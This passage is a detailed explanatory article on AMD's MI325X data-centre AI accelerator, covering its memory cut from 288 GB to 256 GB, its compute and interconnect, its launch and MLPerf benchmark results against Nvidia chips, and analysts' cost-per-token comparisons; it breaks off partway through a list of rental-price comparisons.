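# AMD Instinct MI325X: specifications, performance, cost and sales

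## What the MI325X is and what its specifications say

The AMD Instinct MI325X is a data-centre accelerator, a processor for training and running large AI models. The American chip designer AMD announced it in June 2024 and launched it that October. It keeps the compute silicon of AMD's previous model, the MI300X, which came out in December 2023, and adds larger and faster memory. AMD positioned it as a competitor to the H200 from Nvidia, the market leader. Nvidia had made the H200 in much the same way, by giving its older H100 better memory. Analysts later reported poor sales of the MI325X, and the chip became a reference point in US rules on exports to China.

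Accelerators like the MI325X developed from graphics cards, and engineers still call them GPUs (graphics processing units). While an ordinary processor works through a varied program a few steps at a time, a GPU performs the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once. This suits neural networks because almost all of their computation is multiplying large matrices.

### Prefill, decode and memory

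A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases, which place quite different demands on the hardware.

In the first phase, prefill, the chip reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds or thousands of multiplications. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second phase, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token and does very little arithmetic with them. The usual limit is therefore memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel from memory to the compute units.

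Memory capacity limits how large a model a chip can hold, how long conversations can be and how many users it can serve at once. Besides the model's weights, the chip has to store intermediate results for every token it has already read or written, so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result in it), grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. Serving more users together in a batch also makes decode far more efficient, because the chip reads the weights once to produce one token for each user.

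### From 288 GB to 256 GB

At the Computex trade show in Taipei on 2 June 2024, AMD (2024) announced the MI325X with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second (TB/s), for release in the fourth quarter. In a footnote, the company called the capacity a projection and warned that production chips might differ. When AMD (2024) launched the chip in San Francisco on 10 October, the capacity was 256 GB and the bandwidth was unchanged. AMD planned production shipments for the fourth quarter of 2024 and expected Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Supermicro and other server makers to have systems widely available from the first quarter of 2025.

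The MI300X and the MI325X both have eight stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in the same package as the processor. The difference in capacity comes from the size of each stack. The MI300X uses 24 GB HBM3 stacks, for a total of 192 GB. *AMD Plans Massive Memory Instinct MI325X for Q4'24, Lays Out Accelerator Roadmap* (Smith, 2024), published by the hardware site AnandTech, attributes the MI325X's original figure of 288 GB to the newer HBM3E generation, in which makers could stack twelve dies for 36 GB per stack. The finished chip has 32 GB per stack, for a total of 256 GB, according to AMD's white paper on its architecture.

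AMD explained the memory cut only when a journalist asked. It said software optimisations now allowed models to make do with somewhat less memory, according to *AMD explains Instinct accelerator MI355X and cuts memory in MI325X*, heise online's report from the launch event. Heise found this hard to believe and guessed that the 36 GB stacks had become too expensive for the target price or had sold out.

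The guess is reasonable. Smith had warned in June that AMD would have to compete for scarce memory, since Micron, one of the three large makers, had already sold all its output for 2024. Shortly before the launch, only SK hynix had begun mass production of twelve-die stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X*. AMD also promised 288 GB for its next generation at the same event where it cut the MI325X's memory, which would be an odd choice if software had made the extra memory unnecessary. But nobody has documented a shortage. The only explicit statement that AMD had trouble securing 36 GB stacks is in *AMD Instinct MI325X to feature 256GB HBM3E memory, CDNA4-based MI355X with 288GB* (harlan4096, 2024), a news item that a forum user copied from elsewhere and that names no source.

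The cut from 288 GB to 256 GB per chip slightly reduced AMD's lead over the H200, from 2.0 to 1.8 times the H200's 141 GB. It mattered more for servers. Smith reported that AMD had presented 2.3 TB on an eight-chip server as a threshold because a model with a trillion weights would fit. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, such a model needs 2,000 GB. Eight 288 GB chips would have left 304 GB for the KV cache and everything else. Eight 256 GB chips can still hold the model, but they leave only 48 GB, so the server could serve few users.

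In the chip's data sheet, AMD claims that a single MI325X can hold a one-trillion-parameter model. That would allow about two bits per weight, but the smallest number format in the sheet's list of peak speeds has eight. The claim makes sense only for the board of eight MI325Xs.

### Unchanged compute, higher power

The MI325X is the same as the MI300X except for its memory. Both use CDNA 3, AMD's compute architecture at the time, which divides the processor into twelve small dies, or chiplets. Eight compute chiplets sit in pairs on top of four others, which together contain a 256 MB cache and the connections to memory and other chips. Each compute chiplet has 40 compute units, but AMD switches off two so that it can use dies with small manufacturing faults. This leaves 304 working units on the whole chip.

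The peak speed follows by multiplication. One compute unit can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format), and the clock runs at up to 2.1 billion cycles per second:

304 × 4,096 × 2.1 billion ≈ 2,615 trillion operations per second.

The rate per cycle halves for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, which lowers the result to 1,307 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). AMD's engineers calculated both figures in May 2024, months before the launch, which was possible because nothing in the formula had changed since the MI300X.

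These are dense figures. Accelerators from both companies can skip some of the work when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, and vendors often quote the resulting doubled speed. For instance, NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 TFLOP/s in FP8 with this "sparsity", so its dense speed is 1,979 TFLOP/s. The table below also uses dense figures, and its last column covers the B200, the first widely sold chip of NVIDIA's following generation, Blackwell. The B200's per-chip figures come from Lenovo Press, the server maker's documentation arm.

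| | MI325X | MI300X | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 256 GB HBM3E | 192 GB HBM3 | 141 GB HBM3E | 180 GB HBM3E |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 6.0 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s |
| Dense BF16, TFLOP/s | 1,307 | 1,307 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Dense FP8, TFLOP/s | 2,615 | 2,615 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| FP4 (4-bit) support | No | No | No | Yes, 9,000 TFLOP/s dense |
| Power limit | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
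| Scale-up domain | 8 chips | 8 chips | 8 chips | 8 chips (72 Blackwell chips in the GB200 NVL72) |

Some of the entries vary between documents. NVIDIA lists a total bandwidth of 64 TB/s for its eight-chip B200 system, or 8 TB/s per chip, which is slightly above Lenovo's number. The MI325X figures of 257 GB and 5.3 TB/s in AMD's brochure for the whole Instinct family are misprints; the data sheet and the white paper agree on the values above.

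Compared with the MI300X, the MI325X has 33% more memory, 13% more bandwidth, the same peak compute and a 33% higher power limit. The bandwidth gain is modest for a new generation of memory. Memory makers expected HBM3E to reach more than 9 gigabits per second per pin, but AMD runs it at 6.0, compared with 5.2 for the HBM3 on the MI300X. Smith attributed the lower speed to the memory controller, which AMD had designed for HBM3.

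In June, Smith had expected the power limit to stay near 750 W rather than rise by 250 W, because the clock speed had not changed and faster memory alone should not draw much more power. AMD's documents give no reason for the increase. The chip may be able to hold a higher clock speed under heavy load, where an MI300X would have to slow down to stay within its limit, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI325X Launched and the MI355X is Coming* mentions some benefit from tuning the core frequencies. A higher sustained clock speed would not appear in the peak figures, since both chips have the same maximum clock.

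On paper, the change made the chip less efficient. Dividing dense FP8 speed by the power limit gives 2.6 TFLOP/s per watt for the MI325X, 2.8 for the H200, 3.5 for the MI300X and 4.5 for the B200. The MI325X has 1.3 times the speed of the H200 but 1.4 times its power limit. The B200 has the same 1,000 W limit as the MI325X and 1.7 times its FP8 speed, and the AMD chip leads it only in memory capacity. The B200 can also compute in FP4, which takes half the memory of FP8 and doubles the peak speed. The following year, AMD (2025) launched the MI350 series, which added FP4 and has the 288 GB of memory originally announced for the MI325X.

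### The board of eight

Customers normally install the MI325X in groups of eight, which AMD mounts on a standard baseboard. The baseboard has the same design as the MI300X's, and AMD markets the new board as a drop-in replacement for the old one. The eight chips hold 2,048 GB of memory. They draw up to 8 kW, compared with 6 kW for eight MI300X chips, so a server maker who swaps the boards has to provide power and cooling for another 2 kW. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X*, a reference page from a semiconductor research firm, puts the total at 1.69 kW per accelerator once the host processors, network cards and cooling are included.

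Each of the eight chips on the board has a direct link to each of the other seven, an arrangement called a full mesh. A link carries 128 GB/s, counting both directions, so each chip has a total of 896 GB/s, nearly the same as the 900 GB/s that Nvidia quotes for the H200. SemiAnalysis lists 448 GB/s because it counts only one direction. Nvidia's eight-chip boards route traffic through switches, so two chips can use their whole bandwidth to exchange data with each other. Two chips on AMD's board can use only the link between them, which has a seventh of the total bandwidth. When all eight chips exchange data at the same time, every link is busy and the mesh has little disadvantage compared with switches.

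Chips must exchange data often when a model is too large for one of them. Engineers commonly split each layer of the model across several chips, a method called tensor parallelism. The chips must then combine their partial results at every layer, for every token, and each has to wait for the others. The size of the scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links, therefore matters. For the MI325X, that group has at most eight chips. Traffic to another server goes over Ethernet, typically through a network card of 400 gigabits per second for each chip. That is 50 GB/s, about a ninth of what the chip can send over the mesh. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system, has 72 Blackwell chips in a single domain, with a total of 13.5 TB of memory according to the system builder Exxact.

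### One model on one chip

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, for example. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they occupy 140 GB of memory.

An MI325X can hold all 140 GB of the model's weights and has 116 GB left for the KV cache. An MI300X would have 52 GB left, and a B200 40 GB. An H200 would have only 1 GB for both the cache and the software's working memory, so in practice an operator would split the model over two H200s or compress the weights to 8 bits. The MI325X has only a third more memory than the MI300X, but more than twice as much room for the cache, because the weights take up the same amount of memory on both chips.

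Speed in decode depends on bandwidth. To produce one token the chip has to read all 140 GB once, and at 6 TB/s this takes

140 GB ÷ 6,000 GB/s ≈ 0.023 seconds.

A single user can therefore receive at most about 43 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic. For the MI300X the same division gives 26 milliseconds and 38 tokens per second. (The rule holds for models like this one, which use every weight for every token. Many newer models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their weights each time and so run faster than their size suggests.)

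Arithmetic takes up little of the time needed to generate a token. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 0.14 trillion operations for the whole model, and the chip could perform about 30 trillion in the 23 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. With one user, its arithmetic units are more than 99% idle. Computing would take as long as reading the weights with a batch of about 218 users, but the chip must also read every user's KV cache, which adds to the time. Prefill is limited by computing instead. A prompt of 2,048 tokens needs about 287 trillion operations, which take 0.2 seconds at peak speed, while generating an answer of the same length takes at least 48 seconds.

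### The limits of peak figures

All of these are upper bounds, and AMD's own measurements give an idea of how far actual performance falls below them. For its launch claims against the H200, AMD ran Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the same model, on one MI325X with FP8 weights, and timed a prompt and an answer of 2,048 tokens each. At 8 bits the weights take up 70 GB and reading them once takes 12 milliseconds, so the whole answer should take at least 24 seconds. AMD measured 48.0 seconds, twice the minimum. Prefill would take a tenth of a second at peak speed, so it explains almost none of the gap. A large batch could account for part of it, because the chip would have many caches to read, but AMD did not state how many requests the chip was handling at once.

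Actual performance also depends on factors the data sheet doesn't list, such as how much of the nominal bandwidth a program can use, how long the chip can hold its top clock speed, and how much time eight chips lose waiting for each other. These depend mostly on software. AMD's platform, ROCm, is younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and programs that serve language models must be tuned closely to each chip to come near its limits. The MI300X already had more memory, more bandwidth and a higher peak speed than the H200. But in *AMD's Instinct MI325X smiles for the camera*, a Tom's Hardware report from the CES trade show after the launch, Anton Shilov judged that the MI300X had not been able to use its hardware fully, probably because of its software. The MI325X has the same compute silicon and also runs on ROCm.

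## Benchmark results from AMD and MLPerf

Published measurements of the MI325X come mainly from AMD's own launch tests and from MLPerf, the industry's main public benchmark. In AMD's tests, the chip outperformed the H200 by 20% to 40% in inference (running a trained model), but the two chips performed about the same in MLPerf.

### AMD's launch claims

At the October 2024 launch, AMD compared one MI325X with one H200 on three openly available language models. The table combines AMD's headline claims with the measurements in its footnotes. FP16 is a 16-bit format with the same peak speed as BF16.

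| Model and format | Prompt + answer, tokens | MI325X | H200 | Measured ratio | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, FP16 | 128 + 128 | 0.637 s | 0.811 s | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, FP8 | 2,048 + 2,048 | 48.0 s | 62.7 s | 1.31 | 1.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, FP16 | 128 + 4,096 | 4,598 tokens/s | 2,701 tokens/s | 1.70 | 1.4 |

For Llama and Mixtral the measurements would have supported larger claims than AMD made, and the company did not explain the difference.

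The tests suited the MI325X because most of the time in each goes to decode, where the chip benefits from having 1.25 times the bandwidth of the H200. The performance ratios for Mistral and Llama are close to that figure. Mixtral also benefits from the MI325X's larger memory. Its roughly 47 billion weights take up 93 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 163 GB for the KV cache on the MI325X and 48 GB on the H200, so the AMD chip can serve a much larger batch. AMD did not state the batch sizes used in the tests.

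AMD's staff tested both chips in these comparisons, so the H200's results depend on how well they set up Nvidia's software. They used Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM serving framework for the H200, and the open-source vLLM with a pre-release version of ROCm for the MI325X. The MI325X also had a higher power limit.

For servers with eight chips, AMD claimed a lead over Nvidia's H200 of 40% on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, and 20% on the 70B version, according to Mujtaba's *AMD Instinct MI325X Is The First AI GPU To Pack 256 GB*, a report on the hardware site Wccftech. For the 405B comparison, AMD tested only its own server and took the H200's score, 3,039.7 tokens per second, from Nvidia's documentation, according to a footnote in AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance*. For training, AMD claimed only that eight MI325Xs would match eight H200s or beat them by up to 10%.

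### How MLPerf works

MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members including chip makers, produces the MLPerf benchmarks. Miro Hodak, an AMD engineer, co-chaired its inference working group in 2025. Entrants run the tests themselves under the consortium's rules, and MLCommons publishes the results after peer review, twice a year each for inference and training.

Most entries are in the closed division, where everyone must run the same model and prepare the data the same way. Entrants in the open division may alter the model, so *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026), which AMD commissioned from Principled Technologies, warns against direct comparisons between the two divisions. Entrants in both can store the weights in a shorter number format, but in the closed division the answers must still reach 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy.

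The language test that most companies enter uses Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. According to AIwire (2024), it consists of 24,576 questions, with prompts and answers of up to 1,024 tokens each. In the offline scenario, the system has all the questions from the start and can process them in whatever batches are fastest. In the server scenario, the questions arrive over time, as they would from live users, and the system must begin each answer within 2 seconds and take no more than 200 milliseconds per token after that. Both scenarios are scored by total tokens per second.

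Companies choose which tests to enter and tune their systems for each one. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025) describe AMD's tuning in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Inference v5.1 Submission*. The engineers rearranged the weights in memory, picked the fastest routine for each size of matrix, adjusted vLLM's scheduling and switched off the host processor's sleep states. For Llama 2 70B, they also capped the MI325X's clock at 1.7 GHz, below its 2.1 GHz maximum. They did not explain why the lower cap was faster, but the chip would probably have run into its power limit otherwise.

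Tuning can matter more than the choice of chip. Nvidia raised the H100's server score on Llama 2 70B by 44% between the August 2024 and April 2025 MLPerf rounds without changing the hardware. XPU.pub's *Nvidia Blackwell Shines, AMD MI325X Debuts in Latest MLPerf*, an independent analysis, suggests that Nvidia tuned the H100 because it expected AMD to enter the MI325X.

### The inference round of April 2025

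AMD entered the MI325X in version 5.0 of the MLPerf inference benchmark. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell & AMD MI325X Showdown In Latest MLPerf Inference Benchmarks* lists the scores below, which are for systems of eight chips. The image test uses Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates pictures from text.

| Eight chips | Llama 2 70B offline, tokens/s | Llama 2 70B server, tokens/s | Images/s, offline | Images/s, server |
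|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X | 33,928 | 30,724 | 17.10 | 16.18 |
| H100 | 31,306 | 31,106 | 18.37 | 16.04 |
| H200 | 34,988 | 33,071 | 19.45 | 18.30 |
| B200 | 98,858 | 98,443 | 30.38 | 28.44 |

On Llama 2 70B, the MI325X reached 97% of the H200's speed in the offline scenario and 93% in the server scenario. It beat the older H100 by 8% offline and trailed it by 1% in the server scenario. In image generation, it reached 88% of the H200's speed in both scenarios.

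These scores are second-hand, but they fit with other evidence. XPU.pub also found the MI325X about level with the H100 and behind the H200. In the following round, AMD scored 32,028 tokens per second in the server scenario, according to Principled Technologies, which took the figure from MLCommons' results. Arunachalam and colleagues report an improvement of about 4% since April, which implies an April score of roughly 30,800.

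The B200 was 2.9 times as fast as the MI325X offline and 3.2 times as fast in the server scenario. Part of that lead comes from NVIDIA running the B200 in FP4, a number format the MI325X does not support. The B200's peak FP8 throughput is only 1.7 times the MI325X's. The difference in format may not matter much to a customer, since the FP4 answers met the benchmark's accuracy target.

Why did the MI325X's larger memory not put it ahead of the H200? The test hardly needs it. In FP8 the weights of Llama 2 70B occupy 70 GB, which leaves 71 GB on an H200. Each token in the cache takes up

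80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) ≈ 164,000 bytes

if the cache is also in FP8, so a request of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, needs about 0.34 GB. An H200 can therefore hold some 210 of the longest requests at once. With a batch of that size, its arithmetic already takes about as long as reading the weights, and more memory would add little. The MI325X has room for about 550.

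With batches this large, arithmetic speed matters more than bandwidth, so the clock cap hurts performance. At 1.7 GHz, the MI325X's peak FP8 throughput falls from 2,615 to 2,117 TFLOP/s, only 7% above the H200's nominal figure. The H200 may not hold its top clock either, but AMD's engineers clearly could not use the full advantage shown on the company's data sheet.

AMD did not enter two new tests in this round. One ran Llama 2 70B with much stricter limits on response time. The other ran Llama 3.1 405B, and only Nvidia and its partners entered it. XPU.pub inferred that AMD preferred to spend its engineers' time on existing customers such as Meta.

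### Fine-tuning in June 2025

AMD first entered MLPerf's training benchmark in June 2025, with version 5.0. It chose one task, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B to summarise US government reports of up to 8,192 tokens. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. The score is the number of minutes the model takes to reach a set quality.

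Three server makers entered systems with eight MI325Xs each. Supermicro's liquid-cooled system finished in 21.75 minutes, Gigabyte's in 22.1 and Quanta's in 22.43. AMD (2025) claimed that its own entry led the H200 by up to 8%, which is within the range it promised at launch. However, XPU.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* had to take Nvidia's results on this test from the previous round. If AMD did the same, its lead is over software that was about half a year older. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Training v5.0 is Out* pointed out that the bars in AMD's chart also seem not to start at zero, which makes the lead look larger than it is.

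The MI325X was up to 30% faster than the MI300X on this task, even though the two chips have the same peak speed and arithmetic is usually the limit in training, as in prefill. The MI325X's higher power limit may have helped. Its extra 64 GB of memory may also have helped, since a chip that runs short of memory in training has to discard intermediate results and compute them again. AMD published no test that separates the two effects.

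Results from a single eight-chip server give little indication of how well a chip would train a large model from scratch, which takes hundreds or thousands of chips. The round also included a test of this kind of training, based on Llama 3.1 405B, but only systems with Nvidia chips ran it, each using between 512 and 8,192 chips.

### Later rounds

In September 2025 (inference v5.1), AMD improved its MI325X scores on Llama 2 70B by about 2% offline and 4% in the server scenario. It also entered Mixtral 8x7B and the stricter version of the Llama test, called interactive. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* (2025) compares the results with the average of the H200 systems that Nvidia's partners had entered:

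- Llama 2 70B: equal offline and in the server scenario, 88% in interactive
- Mixtral 8x7B: 111% offline, equal in the server scenario
- Stable Diffusion XL: 97% offline, 88% in the server scenario

An average of this kind is not an official MLPerf measure, and it is easier to beat than the best H200 result. AMD first included the H200 NVL, a plug-in card version of the chip, and later corrected the comparison. The choice of baseline also accounts for some of the apparent progress since April. AMD's new server result is 97% of the H200's April score.

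The most surprising of these results is that the MI325X did worse in the interactive scenario than in the other Llama scenarios. The interactive scenario allows 450 milliseconds for the first token and 40 milliseconds for each one after it, which forces the system to use smaller batches. Bandwidth should then matter more, which ought to favour the MI325X. But smaller batches also mean smaller matrices, for which Arunachalam and colleagues had to tune the software separately. This was AMD's first attempt at the test, so the software may well be the cause of the shortfall.

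MangoBoost, a company that makes data-centre systems, entered a cluster of four MI300X servers and two MI325X servers in the same round. It produced 169,197 tokens per second offline and 153,076 in the server scenario, or 94% of what the machines would achieve separately. An owner of MI300X servers can apparently add newer ones with little loss of performance. But Llama 2 70B fits on one chip, so the cluster only had to balance the queries between servers. The result is therefore little guide to performance on models that have to run across several servers.

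AMD also said its next chip, the MI355X, was 2.7 times as fast as the MI325X on Llama 2 70B. This compares FP4 on the new chip with FP8 on the old one, and AMD submitted the new result in the open division, although it says it followed the closed division's rules. AMD's announcement attributes the gain to the server scenario, but its engineers entered the MI355X only in the offline scenario. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* supports the offline reading. It lists 93,045 tokens per second offline for eight MI355Xs, which is 2% more than 2.7 times the MI325X's April score.

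Training results compare the two generations more fairly, because AMD used FP8 for both. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MI355X completed fine-tuning in 10.18 minutes in the November 2025 round, 2.1 times as fast as the MI325X. This implies about 21.4 minutes for the MI325X, barely faster than Supermicro's time in June.

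By 2026 the MI325X's inference score had stopped rising. In the April round, MangoBoost's server result was 31,889 tokens per second, slightly below AMD's result from the previous September. In June, one of AMD's first multi-server training entries used 64 MI325Xs in eight servers to train the image generator FLUX.1 (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*).

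### Where the launch claims and MLPerf differ

At launch, AMD claimed a 20% lead over the H200 on Llama 3.1 70B. Half a year later, the MI325X was 3% to 7% behind in MLPerf on Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size, also in FP8. Both results can be right because the tests differed. AMD timed a long answer on a single chip, probably with few requests at once, so speed depended mainly on memory bandwidth. MLPerf measures total output from large batches. Nvidia had also improved its software in the meantime, as the H100's 44% gain shows, and it tuned its own systems for MLPerf. The launch figures are therefore best read as results for workloads that suit the chip. The MI325X later beat the H200 average in MLPerf only on Mixtral, the model for which AMD had claimed its largest lead, and the margin was 11% rather than the claimed 40%.

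MLPerf measures only a few points on the tradeoff between the speed each user sees and the number of users a server can handle. Its server limit of 200 milliseconds per token allows speeds as low as 5 tokens per second, while its interactive limit requires at least 25. A system can score well under one limit and poorly under the other, as the MI325X did.

MLPerf scores do not reflect electricity use unless an entrant submits separate power measurements, which few do. If every chip drew its full rated power, the MI325X would have produced about 4.2 tokens per joule in the April offline test and the H200 about 6.2.

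The largest gap in the MLPerf results is for very large models, where the MI325X's memory should help most. AMD did not enter the MI325X in the tests of Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights that joined the benchmark in September 2025. The evidence on models of this size therefore comes from other sources, mainly SemiAnalysis's throughput tests. AMD estimates that Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits needs four MI325Xs or seven H200s. DeepSeek-R1 in FP8 would leave about 1,380 GB free on a server with eight MI325Xs and 460 GB on one with eight H200s.

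## Analysts' comparisons of cost

The MI325X looks cheap by the simplest measure, cost per peak FLOP, but less so as the measures get closer to actual use. Cost per peak FLOP divides a chip's hourly cost by the top speed on its data sheet, while cost per delivered FLOP uses the speed it reaches when multiplying real matrices. Cost per million tokens uses the output of a whole system running a particular model, so it also reflects memory, the links between chips and the serving framework.

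### Cost per peak FLOP

SemiAnalysis estimates in 2026 that an MI325X costs a very large cloud company $1.10 an hour. This is a total cost of ownership (TCO), which includes the server, electricity, data-centre space and the cost of capital. Dividing it by the chip's dense BF16 speed gives

$1.10 ÷ 1.307 PFLOP/s ≈ $0.84 per PFLOP/s-hour,

where 1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s. The table repeats the calculation for FP8, bandwidth and memory. The rates for the other two chips, from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, come from the same cost model.

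| Cost per hour | MI325X | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | $1.10 | $1.22 | $1.73 |
| Per PFLOP/s, dense BF16 | $0.84 | $1.23 | $0.77 |
| Per PFLOP/s, dense FP8 | $0.42 | $0.62 | $0.38 |
| Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $0.18 | $0.25 | $0.22 |
| Per 100 GB of memory | $0.43 | $0.87 | $0.96 |

On paper, the MI325X costs about 30% less than the H200 per unit of arithmetic and bandwidth, and half as much per unit of memory. The B200 is slightly cheaper than the MI325X for arithmetic, and in FP4 its cost falls to $0.19 per PFLOP/s-hour, less than half the MI325X's cost in FP8. For neoclouds, the smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, SemiAnalysis puts the MI325X at $1.32 an hour and the H200 at $1.59, which widens AMD's discount from 10% to 17%.

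The MI325X needs 23% more electricity than the H200 once the rest of the server is included, so its lower overall cost must come from cheaper equipment. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), an earlier SemiAnalysis study, compared clusters of about 16,000 MI300Xs and H200s. Nearly 40% of AMD's cost advantage came from cheaper networking, and the rest from cheaper accelerators.

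These rates are estimates of what owners pay, and SemiAnalysis sells the model that produces them. The rates are far below list prices for renting a chip on demand. Akash Network, which rents out GPUs, found H200 prices from $3.85 to $10.60 an hour between August and October 2026.

### From peak to delivered speed

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and AMD advises looking beyond it. *Posts by Ben Sander*, a series on AMD's developer blog, distinguishes peak FLOPs from max-achievable FLOPs, the highest speed a chip can sustain across a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026, Sander added typical attained FLOPs, which AMD measures on a fixed set of matrices chosen before the test. He attributes the gap between peak and achievable speed to software efficiency and how the chip manages its clock.

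*Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports tests of the MI300A, a related chip that combines CDNA 3 compute with ordinary processor cores. The work its matrix units did per clock cycle matched the data sheet almost exactly, but the clock slowed under load, so the chip reached only 84% of its FP16 peak.

Software limits the MI300X's speed. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues multiplied matrices of the sizes Meta had used to train Llama 70B. In BF16, the MI300X delivered about 620 TFLOP/s, or 47% of its peak, while the H100 and H200 delivered about 720, or 73%. In FP8, the MI300X delivered about 990 TFLOP/s (38%), and the H100 and H200 about 1,280 (65%). To reach these speeds, the MI300X needed a software build that an AMD engineer had made by hand. AMD's public release was slower.

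The MI325X has the same compute silicon as the MI300X. If it delivered no more than the MI300X did in that test, its cost at the 2026 rates would be $1.77 per delivered PFLOP/s-hour in BF16, against $1.69 for the H200, and $1.11 in FP8, against $0.95. To match the H200's cost, the MI325X would have to deliver about 650 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,150 TFLOP/s in FP8. Its higher power limit and two years of software work have probably taken it past the BF16 figure, but most of its 30% theoretical advantage disappears.

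The advantage in memory bandwidth held up better. When Patel and colleagues measured it, the MI300X was clearly ahead of both Nvidia chips. This suggests the MI325X should do best in decode.

### SemiAnalysis' inference study of May 2025

In *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether AMD's servers give more inference per dollar than NVIDIA's. They spent six months on the work and used single eight-chip servers. For each model, they tried every practical degree of tensor parallelism and kept the best result.

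The analysts raised the number of simultaneous users step by step and recorded the throughput per chip and the end-to-end latency, which is the wait for the first token plus the time to generate the rest of the answer. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that faster answers cost more per token because they need smaller batches, which spread the chip's fixed hourly cost over fewer tokens.

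The tests covered Llama 3 70B in FP16, Llama 3 405B in FP8 and DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with about 670 billion weights, in FP8. Each model ran with three combinations of prompt and answer length, chosen to represent chat, reasoning and summarisation. The table shows which chip was cheaper per token for a company that owned its servers.

| Model and software | Chat: 1,000 + 1,000 tokens | Reasoning: 1,000 + 4,000 tokens | Summarisation: 4,000 + 1,000 tokens |
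|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, vLLM (H200 also on TensorRT-LLM) | MI325X at very low latency, then H200; MI325X beats H200 on vLLM again at high latency | MI325X at low latency, then H200, with a smaller gap at high latency | MI325X at low latency, H200 at medium, close at high |
| Llama 3 405B, vLLM (H200 also on TensorRT-LLM) | MI325X beats H200 on vLLM; H200 on TensorRT-LLM cheapest beyond 60 s | MI325X at very low latency, then H200 on TensorRT-LLM | MI325X at low latency, close at high |
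| DeepSeek V3, SGLang | H200, but close between 25 and 40 s | H200 below 100 s; beyond that, MI325X gives up to 20% more per dollar | H200 at low latency; MI325X gives 20–30% more per dollar at medium and high latency |

On DeepSeek V3, the MI325X overtook the H200 in throughput at a latency of 100 seconds for reasoning and 25 seconds for summarisation, both equivalent to roughly 40 tokens per second per user. Services that could accept slower answers gained from the MI325X's larger and faster memory, but the H200 was better for those that needed faster ones. For chat, the analysts thought AMD's small gains were not worth the work of moving to ROCm.

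On Llama 3 70B with many users, the MI325X performed best with the whole model on one chip (TP=1), whereas TP=1 was never the best choice on the MI300X. Even so, the two chips had almost the same cost per token for reasoning requests, because the MI325X's better performance barely offset its higher price.

Nvidia's chips were often faster on Llama 3 70B when there were few users, but the AMD chips cost less per token because they were cheaper to own. The MI325X was better suited to Llama 3 405B because that model depends more on bandwidth, and it had higher throughput than the H200 when both chips ran vLLM.

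TensorRT-LLM usually reversed that result. In the reasoning test, it gave the H200 up to 1.5 times the MI325X's throughput at similar latency. Since the MI325X was ahead of the H200 on vLLM, Nvidia's framework must have raised the H200's speed by more than half where its lead was largest, a bigger effect than the difference in bandwidth between the two chips. The extra speed failed to make up for the H200's higher cost only in summarisation.

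Two omissions favoured AMD. The main comparison left out the B200 because most frameworks did not yet support it properly. In a short preview on the two Llama models with TensorRT-LLM, the B200 far outperformed every other chip. The study also did not test disaggregated serving, in which some servers handle prefill and others decode, so that an operator can tune each group for its task. Chen and colleagues reported that all the major AI labs used this method, but AMD's open software did not yet support it. They concluded that Nvidia won on both speed and cost when using disaggregated serving.

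DeepSeek V3 did not run properly on TensorRT-LLM at the time, so the H200's results for that model come only from SGLang. Those results might also have improved once Nvidia fixed the problem.

### Why owners and renters got different answers

These costs apply to companies that buy their servers. Chen and colleagues found that Nvidia always gave better value to customers renting for less than six months. More than 100 neoclouds offered Nvidia chips on these short rentals and competed on price, while only a handful offered AMD's.

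In the second quarter of 2025, an H200 rented for about $2.50 an hour on a one-month contract. The MI300X cost more than that, although it was usually slower. There were no one-month contracts for the MI325X at all, so the authors calculated the rent at which it would match the H200 in performance per dollar:

- Chat: just under $2.50 an hour, against $1.90 for the MI300X
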